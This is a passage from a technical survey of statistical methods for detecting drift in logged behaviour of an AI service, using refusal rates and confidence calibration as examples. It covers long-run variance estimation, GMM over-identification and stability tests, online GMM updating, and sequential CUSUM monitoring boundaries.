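The cut-off s depends only on when the later record of a pair arrived, so later data never change which pairs count. When a score arrives, the computer multiplies it by the sum of the last s scores, then by a second sum that weights those scores by their distance, and adds the two products to separate totals. The quantity t only divides the second total, so it can grow without any recalculation. (A few further totals correct for the mean.)

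Dropping old scores from the window normally requires storing them. The constant-memory version avoids this by letting the window grow to about twice its intended length, then shrinking it back using sums prepared in advance. In large samples, its mean squared error is 1.01 times that of Newey–West at its best bandwidth, compared with 1.78 times for the first consistent online estimator, from 2009.

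Both s and t grow as a constant times the cube root of n, and the constant depends on how slowly the correlations fade. When Leung and Chan fixed the constant from the first 500 observations of strongly correlated data, the variance estimate was visibly wrong. When they updated it continuously, the estimate was almost as good as with the true constant. The method can also produce a negative variance, or a matrix that is not positive definite, which would make a joint test of the moments in Example B meaningless. Their software includes a correction for this. *Online Generalized Method of Moments for Time Series* (Leung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds its online version of GMM on the same estimator.

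### Self-normalization

Self-normalization avoids estimating Ω. To test whether the mean is μ, let S(t) be the sum of the first t scores and compute

$$G = \frac{n(\bar Y-\mu)^2}{n^{-2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(S_t-\tfrac tn S_n\bigr)^2}.$$

The denominator measures how far the running sum deviates from a straight line. It doesn't converge to Ω as the log grows, but its size and the numerator's are both proportional to Ω. *Dimension-agnostic Change Point Detection* (2023) explains that the unknown Ω therefore cancels, leaving a statistic with a known distribution in large samples. There is no bandwidth to choose, and the 5% critical value is about 45.

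Dette and Gösmann (2018) adapt self-normalization to monitoring in *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection*. For each possible date of a change, they compute the denominator separately from the records before and after it, so that the change does not inflate the denominator. In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring records and a baseline of 50, the actual rate was 7.0% with self-normalization and 14.2% without. With a baseline of 100, the rates were 6.6% and 11.8%.

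This comparison makes self-normalization look better than it should, because the competing method used a bandwidth of only about two records. That bandwidth would recover roughly three quarters of the long-run variance even if the autocovariances were estimated perfectly. A longer bandwidth would have narrowed the gap, but *Selfnormalization for relevant inference with supremum-type statistics* (2026) points out that even an ideal bandwidth often leaves too many false alarms when samples are moderately small or correlation is strong.

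Self-normalization substantially reduces power, as Dette and Gösmann found throughout their simulations of changes in the mean. It also took about 0.32 seconds per simulated run instead of 0.01, which hardly matters for hourly data.

### Daily cycles and correlations that fade slowly

A fixed cycle is predictable and should not count as noise, but the estimators above can include it in the variance. Suppose the refusal share in Example A follows a smooth daily cycle that swings two percentage points either side of its mean. With a bandwidth of 12 hours, Newey–West adds about 0.001 to an estimate that should be 0.0016. With a bandwidth of exactly 24 hours, it adds almost nothing because the weighted autocovariances of the cycle cancel. Daily batch means also cancel the daily cycle, but a weekly cycle still inflates both estimates.

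The cycle also biases the average of any incomplete day. Over the six hours around the cycle's peak, the average is 1.8 points above the mean, more than the standard error of a six-hour average (about 1.4 points). To remove the cycle, the operator can subtract from each record the baseline average for the same hour of the week. In a four-week baseline, each of these 168 averages uses only four values, so subtracting them also removes about a quarter of the noise variance. The estimate of Ω from the remainder therefore needs multiplying by 4/3.

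Such a cycle could come from changes in who is using the service, but it may persist even when the prompt is fixed. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The mean score over 6,930 answers was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1. A trend test with standard errors that allowed for autocorrelation found no drift. However, they attribute 20% of the variance of the three-hourly averages to periodic components, which together swing by 0.139 from peak to trough.

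The paper suggests that providers may save computation at busy times, for example by sending requests to compressed models, but it did not observe this directly. The 20% is probably too high, since frequencies chosen for their high variance also contain some noise. The paper found no peak at exactly 24 hours, and it explains the peaks at 21 and 31 hours as a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week. It covers only one problem and one model, so it shows that an unchanged model version may have a cycle, but not that most do.

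Long memory is a more serious problem. The autocovariances shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so there is no Ω to estimate. The standard error of an average then falls more slowly than 1/√n. In a typical case it falls like n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four. *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* shows that the CUSUM statistic, a standard test for a shift based on cumulative sums, grows without limit under long memory, just as it does after a real shift. Some tests are designed for long memory, such as the rank-based, self-normalized test in *Testing for change-points in long-range dependent time series* (Betken, 2014).

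Apparent long memory in a log may be the result of a changing mean. Nixon and colleagues found that daily requests on their platform rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and fell into early 2026, while the mix of active models changed. If refusal rates differ between groups of users, slow changes like these make even distant records look correlated. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) proves that such changes inflate estimates of Ω and can greatly reduce power. These problems are worse with long bandwidths, which Lazarus and colleagues recommend. Their rule suits a stable baseline, so the operator should remove cycles and changes in the traffic mix before applying it.

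### Drift that inflates the variance estimate

Drift changes the mean, so it inflates the variance estimate if the analyst computes it from the records under test. A step of size δ halfway through the data adds nearly δ²/4 to every short-lag autocovariance, and therefore nearly ℓδ²/4 to the Newey–West estimate. In Example A, with 720 hours and a bandwidth of ℓ = 35, an increase of two percentage points in the refusal rate raises the estimate from 0.0016 to about 0.005. The drift enlarges both the difference between the two halves and its estimated standard error, so their ratio stays below 5 however large the drift, and a monitor with a cut-off of 5 or more would never raise an alarm.

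Automatic bandwidth selection can worsen the problem, because a step in the mean looks like strong correlation and results in a longer bandwidth. Chan (2021), in *Optimal Difference-based Variance Estimators in Time Series*, simulated 200 correlated observations in which the mean rose after the first fifth and returned to its old level for the last fifth. With an automatic bandwidth, the test's power did not rise steadily with the size of the change, because the variance estimate grew without limit. *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization* (2021) recommends self-normalization partly for this reason.

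Chan's own solution is to replace each deviation from the overall mean with a combination of well-separated observations whose weights sum to zero:

$$D_i = 0.1942\,Y_i + 0.2809\,Y_{i-h} + 0.3832\,Y_{i-2h} - 0.8582\,Y_{i-3h}, \qquad h = 2\ell.$$

A constant mean cancels, and a step affects only the few combinations that span it. The estimate of Ω is then a weighted sum of the autocovariances of D, with weights 1 − (k/ℓ)². *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* (2023) tested a related method on simulated series with four changes and found a mean squared error of 276, compared with 974 for an ordinary estimate from regression residuals. For hourly logs, the simple difference (Y(t) − Y(t−168))/√2 also cancels any fixed weekly cycle.

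One can also estimate the variance within separate blocks, so that a shift between blocks doesn't distort the estimate. But in *A Robust Method for Shift Detection in Time Series* (2015), this made the estimate too low in short series without a shift, which increased false alarms.

### Using only the baseline

Most monitoring methods avoid contamination by estimating Ω once, from the baseline sample. Gösmann, Kley and Dette (2020), in *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring*, measured what this costs when the baseline is short. They simulated autoregressions without any change, monitored them for thousands of records at a nominal false-alarm probability of 5%, and repeated the exercise with the true long-run variance. These are the results for their own monitoring scheme with its simplest boundary:

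| Correlation between neighbouring records | Baseline records | False alarms, estimated variance | False alarms, true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The last column shows that errors in the variance estimate cause the excess false alarms. Two older schemes had the same problem. One hundred hourly records cover about four days, and 400 cover about 17. A real log may need more records than this, because the simulated series had no cycles and the simulations used a longer bandwidth for series known to be strongly correlated.

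Gösmann and colleagues suggest updating the variance estimate during monitoring, but they leave the theory to later work. With Leung and Chan's recursive estimator, these updates take little computation. After a drift, however, the estimator would include the new records and inflate the variance estimate, unless the operator used a difference-based version or waited before adding recent data. A longer baseline is safer where one is available.

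### Checks on the baseline

The operator can first plot the average score for each hour of the week, which should reveal any strong cycle. After removing any such cycle, the operator can recompute Ω with bandwidths of 12, 24, 48 and 96 hours. In Example A, the estimate would rise by less than a tenth between 12 and 48 hours and then level off. If the estimate keeps rising as the bandwidth increases, the baseline contains a trend, a shift or long memory, and none of these estimates is safe to use.

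The baseline must also be free of drift. *Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) gives a test for a change inside the baseline, but the test assumes independent observations, so correlation could make it signal drift where there is none. Daily averages are much closer to independent. In Example A, the correlation between neighbouring days' averages is only about 0.03.

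To check whether a few clients determine the result, the operator can leave out the largest clients one at a time and recompute the mean and variance. If either changes a lot, the monitor is mostly tracking that client's behaviour.

The most direct check is to run the complete test on old records from periods with no known change. A 5% test should reject in about one of 20 separate periods, and four or more rejections would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Few operators have 20 such periods, so they can also fit an autoregression to the baseline and simulate thousands of drift-free logs from it. They then run the test on each log, re-estimating the variance each time, and count the false alarms. If the rate is well above 5%, the baseline is too short or the bandwidth is wrong. A rate near 5% is less conclusive, because the simulated logs contain only the kinds of correlation that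 the autoregression can reproduce.

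## Testing at one point in time: over-identification and structural stability

### The J statistic

Once an operator has an estimate of the long-run variance Ω, the J test can check whether all q moment conditions hold at a single value of the parameters. Imagine that the operator knew the true value θ₀. In a large sample, the vector

$$u = \Omega^{-1/2}\sqrt n\,\bar g(\theta_0)$$

would consist of q independent standard normal variables if the conditions hold. The sum of their squares would follow a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom, and a very large sum would be evidence against the conditions.

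The operator has only the fitted value $\hat\theta$, which GMM chooses to bring the moments close to zero, so the sum of squares is smaller than it would be at θ₀. To see how much smaller, let V be the q-by-p matrix of expected derivatives of the moments with respect to the parameters. Near θ₀,

$$\bar g(\hat\theta) \approx \bar g(\theta_0) + V(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

With the efficient weights, A = Ω⁻¹, choosing $\hat\theta$ amounts to a least-squares regression of u on the p columns of M = Ω^(−1/2)V. The rescaled fitted moments are the residuals of that regression:

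$$\Omega^{-1/2}\sqrt n\,\bar g(\hat\theta) \approx (I-P)\,u, \qquad P = M(M'M)^{-1}M'.$$

P is the projection onto the p directions in which a change of parameters can move the moments. The fit removes whatever u contains in those directions, leaving q − p independent normal variables. Therefore

$$J = n\,\bar g(\hat\theta)'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar g(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; u'(I-P)\,u \;\sim\; \chi^2_{q-p}.$$

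For the weekday and weekend refusal rates in the background section, J is 1.35 if the records are independent, well below the 5% critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. J has two terms but only one degree of freedom, because the fitted rate is an average of the two observed rates, so either deviation determines the other. J here equals the square of the usual z statistic for comparing two proportions.

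The chi-square result requires the efficient weights, but estimating Ω requires a value of θ. Hall and Inoue, in *The Large Sample Behaviour of the Generalized Method of Moments Estimator*, describe the usual solution, which is to estimate θ with arbitrary weights, use that value to estimate Ω, and then estimate θ again with the weights $\hat\Omega^{-1}$. It is best to subtract the average moments when estimating Ω, because otherwise a failed condition also inflates the estimated variance and makes J smaller.

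In Example B, J has three degrees of freedom, so it averages about 3 when the conditions hold, and its 5% critical value is 7.81. Suppose success in Swahili has fallen from 72% to 48%, and the operator tests 500 independent tasks, 100 of them in Swahili. The 24-point gap between the languages has a standard error of about 5.5 points. This adds about 19 to the expected value of J, so the test would reject more than 95% of the time.

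J misses a uniform shift in calibration even when the shift happens partway through the log. If θ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 at the halfway point and the traffic mix stays the same, all four conditions hold on average at θ = 0.85. This problem has arisen with real data. In *Structural Stability Testing in Models Estimated by Generalized Method of Moments*, Hall and Sen (1999) applied stability tests to a model of international stock returns that had passed the full-sample test in five of the G7 countries, and found it unstable in all five.

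### Finding the condition that failed

A significant $J$ shows that no single $\theta$ fits all the conditions, but it doesn't identify which condition fails. The fitted deviations can mislead, because one failure pulls $\hat\theta$ away from the value that fits the other conditions. For example, the failure in Swahili also produces a deviation in English, where nothing has changed.

A better method is to drop the suspect condition and see how much J falls. EViews' *IV Diagnostics and Tests*, a manual page for an econometrics program, describes this test. If all the conditions hold, the fall in J follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per dropped condition. Using the same variance estimate for both values of J keeps the difference from being negative. Dropping the Swahili condition from Example B would remove nearly all of the excess.

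The remaining conditions would then fit at about θ = 0.84, which is wrong for both languages. The fitted value also depends on the weights, and efficient weights on the two languages would give about 0.85. Hall and Inoue prove that this dependence arises generally when no θ satisfies the conditions, and that the usual standard errors and tests for θ are then wrong. After a rejection, reporting each group's success rate is more informative than reporting $\hat\theta$.

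### Before and after a release

An operator who knows when a new version went live can split the log at that date, with n₁ records before and n₂ after. Splitting makes even Example A testable, because one condition in each period gives two conditions for a single unknown mean.

Andrews and Fair (1988), in *Inference in Nonlinear Econometric Models with Structural Change*, extended the classical test for a change in regression coefficients to a wide range of models, including ones with correlated data. Their Wald statistic compares separate estimates from the two periods:

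$$W = (\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2)'\left[\frac{\hat\Sigma_1}{n_1}+\frac{\hat\Sigma_2}{n_2}\right]^{-1}(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2), \qquad \Sigma_i = (V_i'\Omega_i^{-1}V_i)^{-1}.$$

If θ has not changed, W follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. In Example A, Ω is 0.0016, so with 30 days of hourly data before a release and seven days after it, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. A rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 5% gives W = 8.5, above the 5% critical value of 3.84. In Example B, with 2,000 independent tasks in each period, a fall in θ from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a W of about 30.

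Ghysels and Hall (1990), in *A Test for Structural Stability of Euler Conditions Parameters*, proposed a predictive test, which takes the estimates from the old data and checks whether the moment conditions hold in the new data. The statistic is

$$PR = n_2\,\bar g_2(\hat\theta_1)'\left[\hat\Omega_2+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\hat V_2(\hat V_1'\hat\Omega_1^{-1}\hat V_1)^{-1}\hat V_2'\right]^{-1}\bar g_2(\hat\theta_1),$$

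with q degrees of freedom. The second term in the brackets allows for error in the old estimates. In Example A, it raises the variance by 168/720, or 23%.

Ghysels, Guay and Hall (1997), in *Predictive tests for structural change with unknown breakpoint*, showed that in large samples PR is the sum of W and a J statistic for the new data. PR and W are therefore equivalent in Example A, where q = p. When q exceeds p, either can be better. If only θ changes, J adds noise but no information. In Example B, PR would detect such a change only about 59% of the time when W detects it 80% of the time. But PR can also detect failures that leave θ almost unchanged. In one calculation by Ghysels and colleagues, with ten conditions, one parameter and an equal shift in every standardized direction, PR had 92% power and W had 32%.

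Ghysels and colleagues found that the predictive test can lose its advantage if the conditions failed before the break and held afterwards, so they suggest also testing the old data with the new estimates. An operator with a trusted baseline mainly needs the original test, which checks the new data with the old estimates. Guay shows in *Optimal Predictive Tests* that this version is optimal when the conditions fail after the break, for a particular weighting of the possible changes.

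A significant result at a known release date does not prove that the release caused the change. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that it may reflect a change at another date. If someone edited the system prompt ten days after the release, comparing the 30 days before the release with the 30 days after it would still show two thirds of the edit's effect.

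### A changed parameter or a failed restriction

Hall and Sen divide the hypothesis of stability into two parts. One is that θ is the same in both periods, which W tests. The other is that the over-identifying restrictions hold in each period, allowing each its own θ. They test this part with

$$O = J_1 + J_2,$$

the sum of the J statistics from the two periods. In large samples W and O are independent if the model is stable, and their sum tests both parts at once. Hall, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Testing for Structural Instability in Moment Restriction Models*, derive the same three distributions by a different method.

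| Statistic | What it tests | Degrees of freedom | In Example B | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | One θ fits one sample | q − p | 3 | 7.81 |
| W | θ is the same in both periods | p | 1 | 3.84 |
| PR | Old θ fits the new data | q | 4 | 9.49 |
| O | Some θ fits each period | 2(q − p) | 6 | 12.59 |
| W + O | The same θ fits both periods | 2q − p | 7 | 14.07 |

Suppose in Example B, W rejects and O does not. The ratio of success to stated confidence has changed, but one ratio still seems to fit every language, prompt length and level of confidence. If θ fell from 0.9 to 0.8, users who relied on the stated confidence could multiply it by 0.8 instead of 0.9 to correct for the change. The operator should still investigate why success fell.

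If O rejects, no such correction will work, and the operator should look at J₁ and J₂ separately. A large J₁ means the restrictions already failed in the baseline, perhaps because calibration always differed between languages, so O can reject even when nothing has changed. A large J₂ after an acceptable J₁ points to a new failure, such as the fall in Swahili. W would probably reject in that case too, since the fitted θ drops from 0.9 to about 0.85, but this would not show that calibration had changed everywhere. W is easy to interpret only when the restrictions hold in both periods.

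O may also miss a real failure when data are scarce. With 100 tasks after the release, 20 of them in Swahili, O would detect the fall from 72% to 48% only about a quarter of the time. J₂ alone would detect it about a third of the time, because it does not include the noise from the baseline. An operator who has already checked the baseline should therefore test J₂ by itself.

All these tests also depend on how the analyst estimates the variance, Ω. EViews allows Ω to differ between the periods, which is sensible if a release changes how variable the scores are. But a short period after a release gives a poor estimate of Ω. In Guay's simulations, tests that estimated Ω without imposing stability had seriously wrong false-rejection rates, and a predictive test that imposed stability did better. Imposing stability is safer in small samples only if the variance has stayed the same.

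### When the date is unknown

Providers can change a model without announcing it, so the operator may have no date at which to split the log. Trying every date and reporting the largest W against the usual cut-off would give too many false alarms. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, developed tests that allow for the search. Let W(τ) be the Wald statistic when the split comes after a fraction τ of the records. The supremum statistic is the largest W(τ) over a range of dates, typically from τ = 0.15 to τ = 0.85. Its limit when nothing has changed is

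$$\sup_\tau W(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \sup_{\tau}\frac{\lVert B(\tau)-\tau B(1)\rVert^2}{\tau(1-\tau)},$$

where B is a p-dimensional Brownian motion, the random path that rescaled cumulative sums approach in large samples. At any single τ the ratio follows the familiar chi-square distribution, but the largest value along the path does not. Econometricians find the critical values by simulating many such paths.

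For Example A, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. The statistic of 8.5 in the earlier example is clearly significant if the operator chose the release date in advance, but falls just short if the operator searched for the date, unless a nearby date gives a larger value.

Two other statistics use the whole range of dates instead of the most extreme one:

$$\text{Ave} = \int W(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \text{Exp} = \log\int e^{W(\tau)/2}\,d\tau,$$

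where both integrals are averages over the dates in the range. The average is best suited to small changes, and the exponential form to large ones. All three also work with PR in place of W. For four conditions and one parameter, as in Example B, and dates in the middle 60% of the log, Ghysels and colleagues give 5% critical values of 17.10 for the supremum, 7.89 for the average and 5.29 for the exponential form. With a known date, the critical value for PR is 9.49.

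Ghysels and colleagues also ran simulations in which the parameter never changed but the moment conditions failed in the second half of the data. In one setting with 200 observations, the supremum Wald test rejected in 1.4% of 1,000 runs and the supremum predictive test in 81.0%. In another setting, the rates were 3.5% and 1.6%, so neither test reliably detected the failure.

The published critical values assume that the data's variance is constant. Boldea and Hall point out that most macroeconomic series violate this assumption, because output and inflation became less variable after 1984. They recommend computing critical values with a wild bootstrap instead. The analyst fits the model with parameters that stay constant over time, multiplies each residual by an independent random number such as +1 or −1, adds the results back to the fitted values, and recomputes the test statistic. Repeating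 this several hundred times shows how large the statistic gets by chance. This bootstrap preserves changes in variance but removes correlation between neighbouring residuals, so it would suit daily averages in Example A better than hourly ones.

A log may also contain several changes. Boldea and Hall describe a sequential procedure that tests for one change against none, then two against one, and so on. To keep the overall error rate at 5% with at most five changes, they suggest running each test at the 1% level.

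The search excludes dates near the ends of the log because W(τ) is unreliable when one side of the split has very little data, and because the supremum would grow without limit if dates arbitrarily close to the ends were included. This is a serious drawback for monitoring. With a 60-day log and the usual range, the search leaves out the last nine days, which are the days an operator cares about most.

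### Updating the test as batches arrive

Recomputing these statistics from the full log becomes slow as data accumulate. The online GMM of Leung and colleagues processes each batch once and discards it. After b − 1 batches, it stores the number of records N, the estimate $\hat\theta$, the average fitted moments U, their average derivatives V, and the running totals for the long-run variance.

When batch b arrives with n_b records, the computer evaluates their average moments and derivatives at the old estimate and combines them with the stored averages:

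$$\hat U_b = \frac{N_{b-1}U_{b-1}+n_b\,\bar g_b(\hat\theta_{b-1})}{N_b}, \qquad \hat V_b = \frac{N_{b-1}V_{b-1}+n_b\,\nabla\bar g_b(\hat\theta_{b-1})}{N_b}.$$

One step then gives the new estimate:

$$\hat\theta_b = \hat\theta_{b-1} - (\hat V_b'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\hat V_b)^{-1}\,\hat V_b'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\hat U_b.$$

The computer updates Ω, re-evaluates the new batch at the new estimate, and shifts the old average to match:

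$$U_b = \frac{N_{b-1}\left[U_{b-1}+V_{b-1}(\hat\theta_b-\hat\theta_{b-1})\right]+n_b\,\bar g_b(\hat\theta_b)}{N_b}.$$

It updates V in the same way, without the shift. The online J statistic is

$$J_b = N_b\,U_b'\,\hat\Omega_b^{-1}U_b,$$

with q − p degrees of freedom as before.

In Example B the moments are linear in θ, so these updates are exact. The average moment is the average of zy minus θ times the average of zc. Apart from the variance totals, the computer could store just those two averages, eight numbers in all, and recalculate the fit for any θ. With nonlinear moments, the method relies on a good starting estimate, and Leung and colleagues suggest a first batch of at least 100 records.

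The shift in the old average is necessary because U would otherwise mix moments evaluated at many different estimates. An earlier online method omits this correction, and in simulations with 200 to 3,200 records its false-rejection rate was far from 5% and its power sometimes fell as the sample grew. The corrected statistic performed about as well as the ordinary J test on the full data. In an application to exchange-rate volatility, online updating was about 160 times as fast as repeatedly refitting the same regression.

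### The statistics T_F and T_U

To test whether the latest batch differs from the earlier data, Leung and colleagues adapt Hall and Sen's approach. Their first statistic uses one estimate for all the data:

$$T_F = N_{b-1}\,U_F'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}U_F + n_b\,\bar g_b(\hat\theta_b)'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar g_b(\hat\theta_b),$$

where U_F is the old average after the shift to $\hat\theta_b$, and $\hat\Omega$ comes from the earlier batches. The two periods have 2q moments between them and share p parameters, so T_F has 2q − p degrees of freedom. The other statistic fits the new batch separately:

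$$T_U = N_{b-1}\,U_{b-1}'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}U_{b-1} + n_b\,\bar g_b(\tilde\theta_b)'\,\tilde\Omega_b^{-1}\,\bar g_b(\tilde\theta_b),$$

where $\tilde\theta_b$ and $\tilde\Omega_b$ use only the new batch. Now there are two sets of parameters, which leaves 2(q − p) degrees of freedom. If T_F rejects and T_U does not, Leung and colleagues infer that the parameter has changed. If both reject, they infer that the moment conditions themselves have failed.

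The paper calls T_F and T_U asymptotically independent, but this cannot be right. T_U is Hall and Sen's O, and T_F is their joint statistic, so in large samples

$$T_F \approx T_U + W.$$

The independent pair is T_U and W = T_F − T_U. W uses only the parts of the moments that a change in θ can affect, and T_U uses only the parts that are left over. T_F contains T_U, so the two are strongly correlated. From the variances of the chi-square distributions, their correlation is

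$$\sqrt{\frac{2(q-p)}{2q-p}},$$

which is 0.93 in Example B.

The error affects how to read the results. When nothing has changed, T_F rejects 5% of the time in Example B, and in about three quarters of those cases T_U also rejects, which under the rule leads one to conclude that the moment conditions fail. If the statistics were independent, T_U would reject in only 5% of those cases. T_F is also a weak test for a change in θ alone. If W, with one degree of freedom, detects a change 80% of the time, T_F, with seven, would detect it only about 49% of the time.

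It is better to test W and T_U separately. If each test uses the 2.5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 4.9%. The difference T_F − T_U can be negative in practice because the two statistics use different variance estimates for the new batch. Using $\hat\Omega$ throughout prevents this if the variance has not changed. Otherwise, the operator can compute the Wald statistic directly.

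### Simulated anomalies and a real sensor

Leung and colleagues tested their detection statistics on simulated streams of 20 batches with 500 records each, repeating the simulation 520 times. They estimated one parameter from two moment conditions, so T_F had three degrees of freedom and T_U two. The parameter changed temporarily in batches 5 and 13. In batches 9 and 17 it kept its usual value, but a variable missing from the fitted model affected the outcome, so the moment conditions failed. One version of the simulation used independent records, and the other used a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5.

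T_U flagged the failed conditions in batch 9 but not the changed parameter in batch 5, as the theory predicts. T_F is sensitive to both kinds of change, and it became more sensitive when the earlier data included every batch that had passed the tests instead of only the first batch. These results support using T_U to distinguish the two causes, but they do not test the claim of independence.

The simulation was also easier than a real log in one respect, because every change began and ended at a batch boundary. If a change begins halfway through a batch, the average shift in that batch is half as large, and its expected contribution to a chi-square statistic is a quarter as large.

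The same paper applies the method to 5.76 million error readings from a gyroscope, divided into 48 batches. A single model fits the first batch but not the full data (the J test gives a p-value of 0.0006). The stability tests accepted only 17 batches as normal, and T_U rejected in 28. Excluding the rejected batches raised the J test's p-value to 0.107. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the tests had already removed batches that fitted badly, and Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the p-value does not account for this selection. An operator who cleans a baseline in the same way will also get a fit that looks better than it should.

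### Assumptions that a log can violate

The theory for online GMM assumes stationary data, an assumption that Leung and colleagues concede may be unrealistic for a very long stream. Using whole days or weeks as batches keeps regular cycles from looking like drift but delays the test.

T_F also assumes that the long-run variance of the new batch is the same as before. Suppose traffic shifts from almost independent records to the ten-turn sessions in the earlier example, which make the variance of an average 3.7 times as large. A 5% test of one mean that still used the old variance would then reject about 31% of the time, even if the refusal rate had not changed.

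Hall and colleagues note that the derivatives V must also stay the same for their large-sample results to hold. In Example B, these derivatives depend on the average stated confidence and on how much of the traffic is in Swahili or has long prompts, so a change in the users can invalidate those results even if θ is constant. If the date is known, the operator can estimate V and Ω separately for each period, as in the formula for W. T_F and T_U need a known date, which is the start of the new batch. Leung and colleagues leave the case of an unknown date to future work.

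Finally, the chi-square critical values are valid only for a single test. Each simulated stream had 16 batches without an anomaly, so a correctly calibrated 5% test applied to every batch would give an average of 0.8 false rejections per stream.

Reusing the same baseline also makes false alarms cluster, because T_U includes the baseline's J statistic every time. Suppose that in Example B this statistic is 8, slightly above its 5% critical value. T_U then exceeds 12.59 whenever a new batch contributes more than 4.6, which happens about 20% of the time even if the batch is unchanged. Testing only the new batch's J statistic avoids this, but false alarms still accumulate as the operator keeps testing.

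## Monitoring continuously with a controlled false-alarm probability

### A clean baseline and a widening boundary

An operator can stop false alarms from accumulating by fixing one rule for the whole run in advance. In the rule that Chu and colleagues designed, the operator first collects a baseline sample of m records. For each new record, the monitor then computes a forecast error, which is the record's score minus the average of all earlier scores. It adds up these errors and raises an alarm the first time the sum crosses a boundary. The sum fluctuates around zero until the behaviour drifts. Most errors then have the same sign, so the sum moves steadily away from zero.

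The boundary has to widen, because a wandering sum eventually exceeds any fixed level. Let σ be the square root of the long-run variance, k the number of new records, and r = 1 + k/m. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=m+1}^{m+k} e_t\Bigr| > \sigma\sqrt m\,\sqrt{r\,\bigl(\log r+2\log(1/\alpha)\bigr)}.$$

In *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, Otto and Breitung (2020) trace this curve to a formula for the probability that Brownian motion ever crosses a boundary of this shape. In large samples, the false-alarm probability is α even if the monitor runs forever.

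A weakness of this version is that its forecasts adapt to the drift. Suppose the refusal rate in Example A rises by one percentage point just as monitoring starts, with a baseline of 1,000 hours, σ = 0.04 and α = 5%. The average forecast error begins at one point but falls to half a point after 1,000 hours, because half the records behind the forecast then come from after the change. If the sum follows its average path, it crosses the boundary after about 474 hours. If the rise is less than about 0.48 points, the sum never crosses on its average path, because the forecasts adapt too soon. Later designs therefore keep the forecast fixed at its baseline value.

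### One estimate and two functions

Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing (2015), in *On the use of estimating functions in monitoring time series*, show that many of these designs have the same structure. An estimating function G, with one component for each parameter, determines the estimate from the baseline:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} G(X_t,\hat\theta_m)=0.$$

A monitoring function H, which must average zero at the true parameter, then turns each new record into an error, and the monitor adds these up:

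$$S(m,k)=\sum_{t=m+1}^{m+k} H(X_t,\hat\theta_m).$$

The alarm sounds at the first k for which

$$w(m,k)\sqrt{S(m,k)'A\,S(m,k)} > c, \qquad w(m,k)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Bigl(1+\frac km\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\frac{k}{m+k}\Bigr)^{-\gamma}.$$

The matrix A puts the components of S on a common scale and is usually the inverse of the long-run variance. The weight w determines the shape of the boundary, and the operator chooses γ between 0 and ½. In Example A, G and H are both Y − μ, $\hat\theta_m$ is the baseline mean, and A is 1/σ². The procedure estimates θ only once, which saves time when the estimate requires a slow numerical search.

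G and H can differ, for example to protect the monitor against outliers. If an outage makes the service refuse everything for an hour and the baseline rate is 4%, that hour adds 0.96 to the sum. In the example below, three such hours would trigger an alarm. A function that levels off for large errors, such as the hyperbolic tangent, limits how much each such hour adds. Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing tested this on simulated data with 100 baseline records, estimating the mean in the ordinary way but monitoring with the hyperbolic tangent. At a nominal level of 5%, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% when 1% of the records were outliers. Without outliers, the monitor detected a shift of half a standard deviation in 99.1% of runs.

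That combination relies on symmetric data. Hourly refusal shares are usually skewed, so the hyperbolic tangent of their deviations from the mean would not average to zero, and the sum would drift even if the model had not changed. Using the same levelling function for G and H avoids this.

### The limit theorem and its conditions

Where the constant c comes from is easiest to see in Example A. When nothing has changed, S is the sum of k new deviations from the true mean, minus k times the error in the baseline mean. Its variance is therefore

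$$\sigma^2\Bigl(k+\frac{k^2}{m}\Bigr)=\sigma^2 k\Bigl(1+\frac km\Bigr).$$

Dividing S by σ√m(1 + k/m) gives a scaled sum with variance u = k/(m + k). As k grows, u rises from 0 towards 1, so the interval from 0 to 1 covers an endless monitoring run. The scaled sum behaves like a Brownian motion W(u) on that interval. With γ = 0, c is 2.24, the level that |W(u)| has a 5% probability of exceeding at some point in the interval.

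Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing prove the general version. With t = k/m and ρ(t) = √m·w(m,k), the largest value of the monitoring statistic converges to

$$\sup_{t>0}\;\rho(t)\,\sqrt{\bigl(W_1(t)-tW_2(1)\bigr)'A\bigl(W_1(t)-tW_2(1)\bigr)}.$$

W₁ represents the noise in the new records. W₂(1) represents the estimation error from the baseline, and its effect grows in proportion to t because every new term in the sum repeats the same error.

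The theorem requires a stationary baseline and functions G and H that are smooth enough in θ to be approximated linearly. The cumulative sums must behave like Brownian motion, which allows serial dependence but excludes long memory. For an unlimited run, the boundary must also grow at least in proportion to k.

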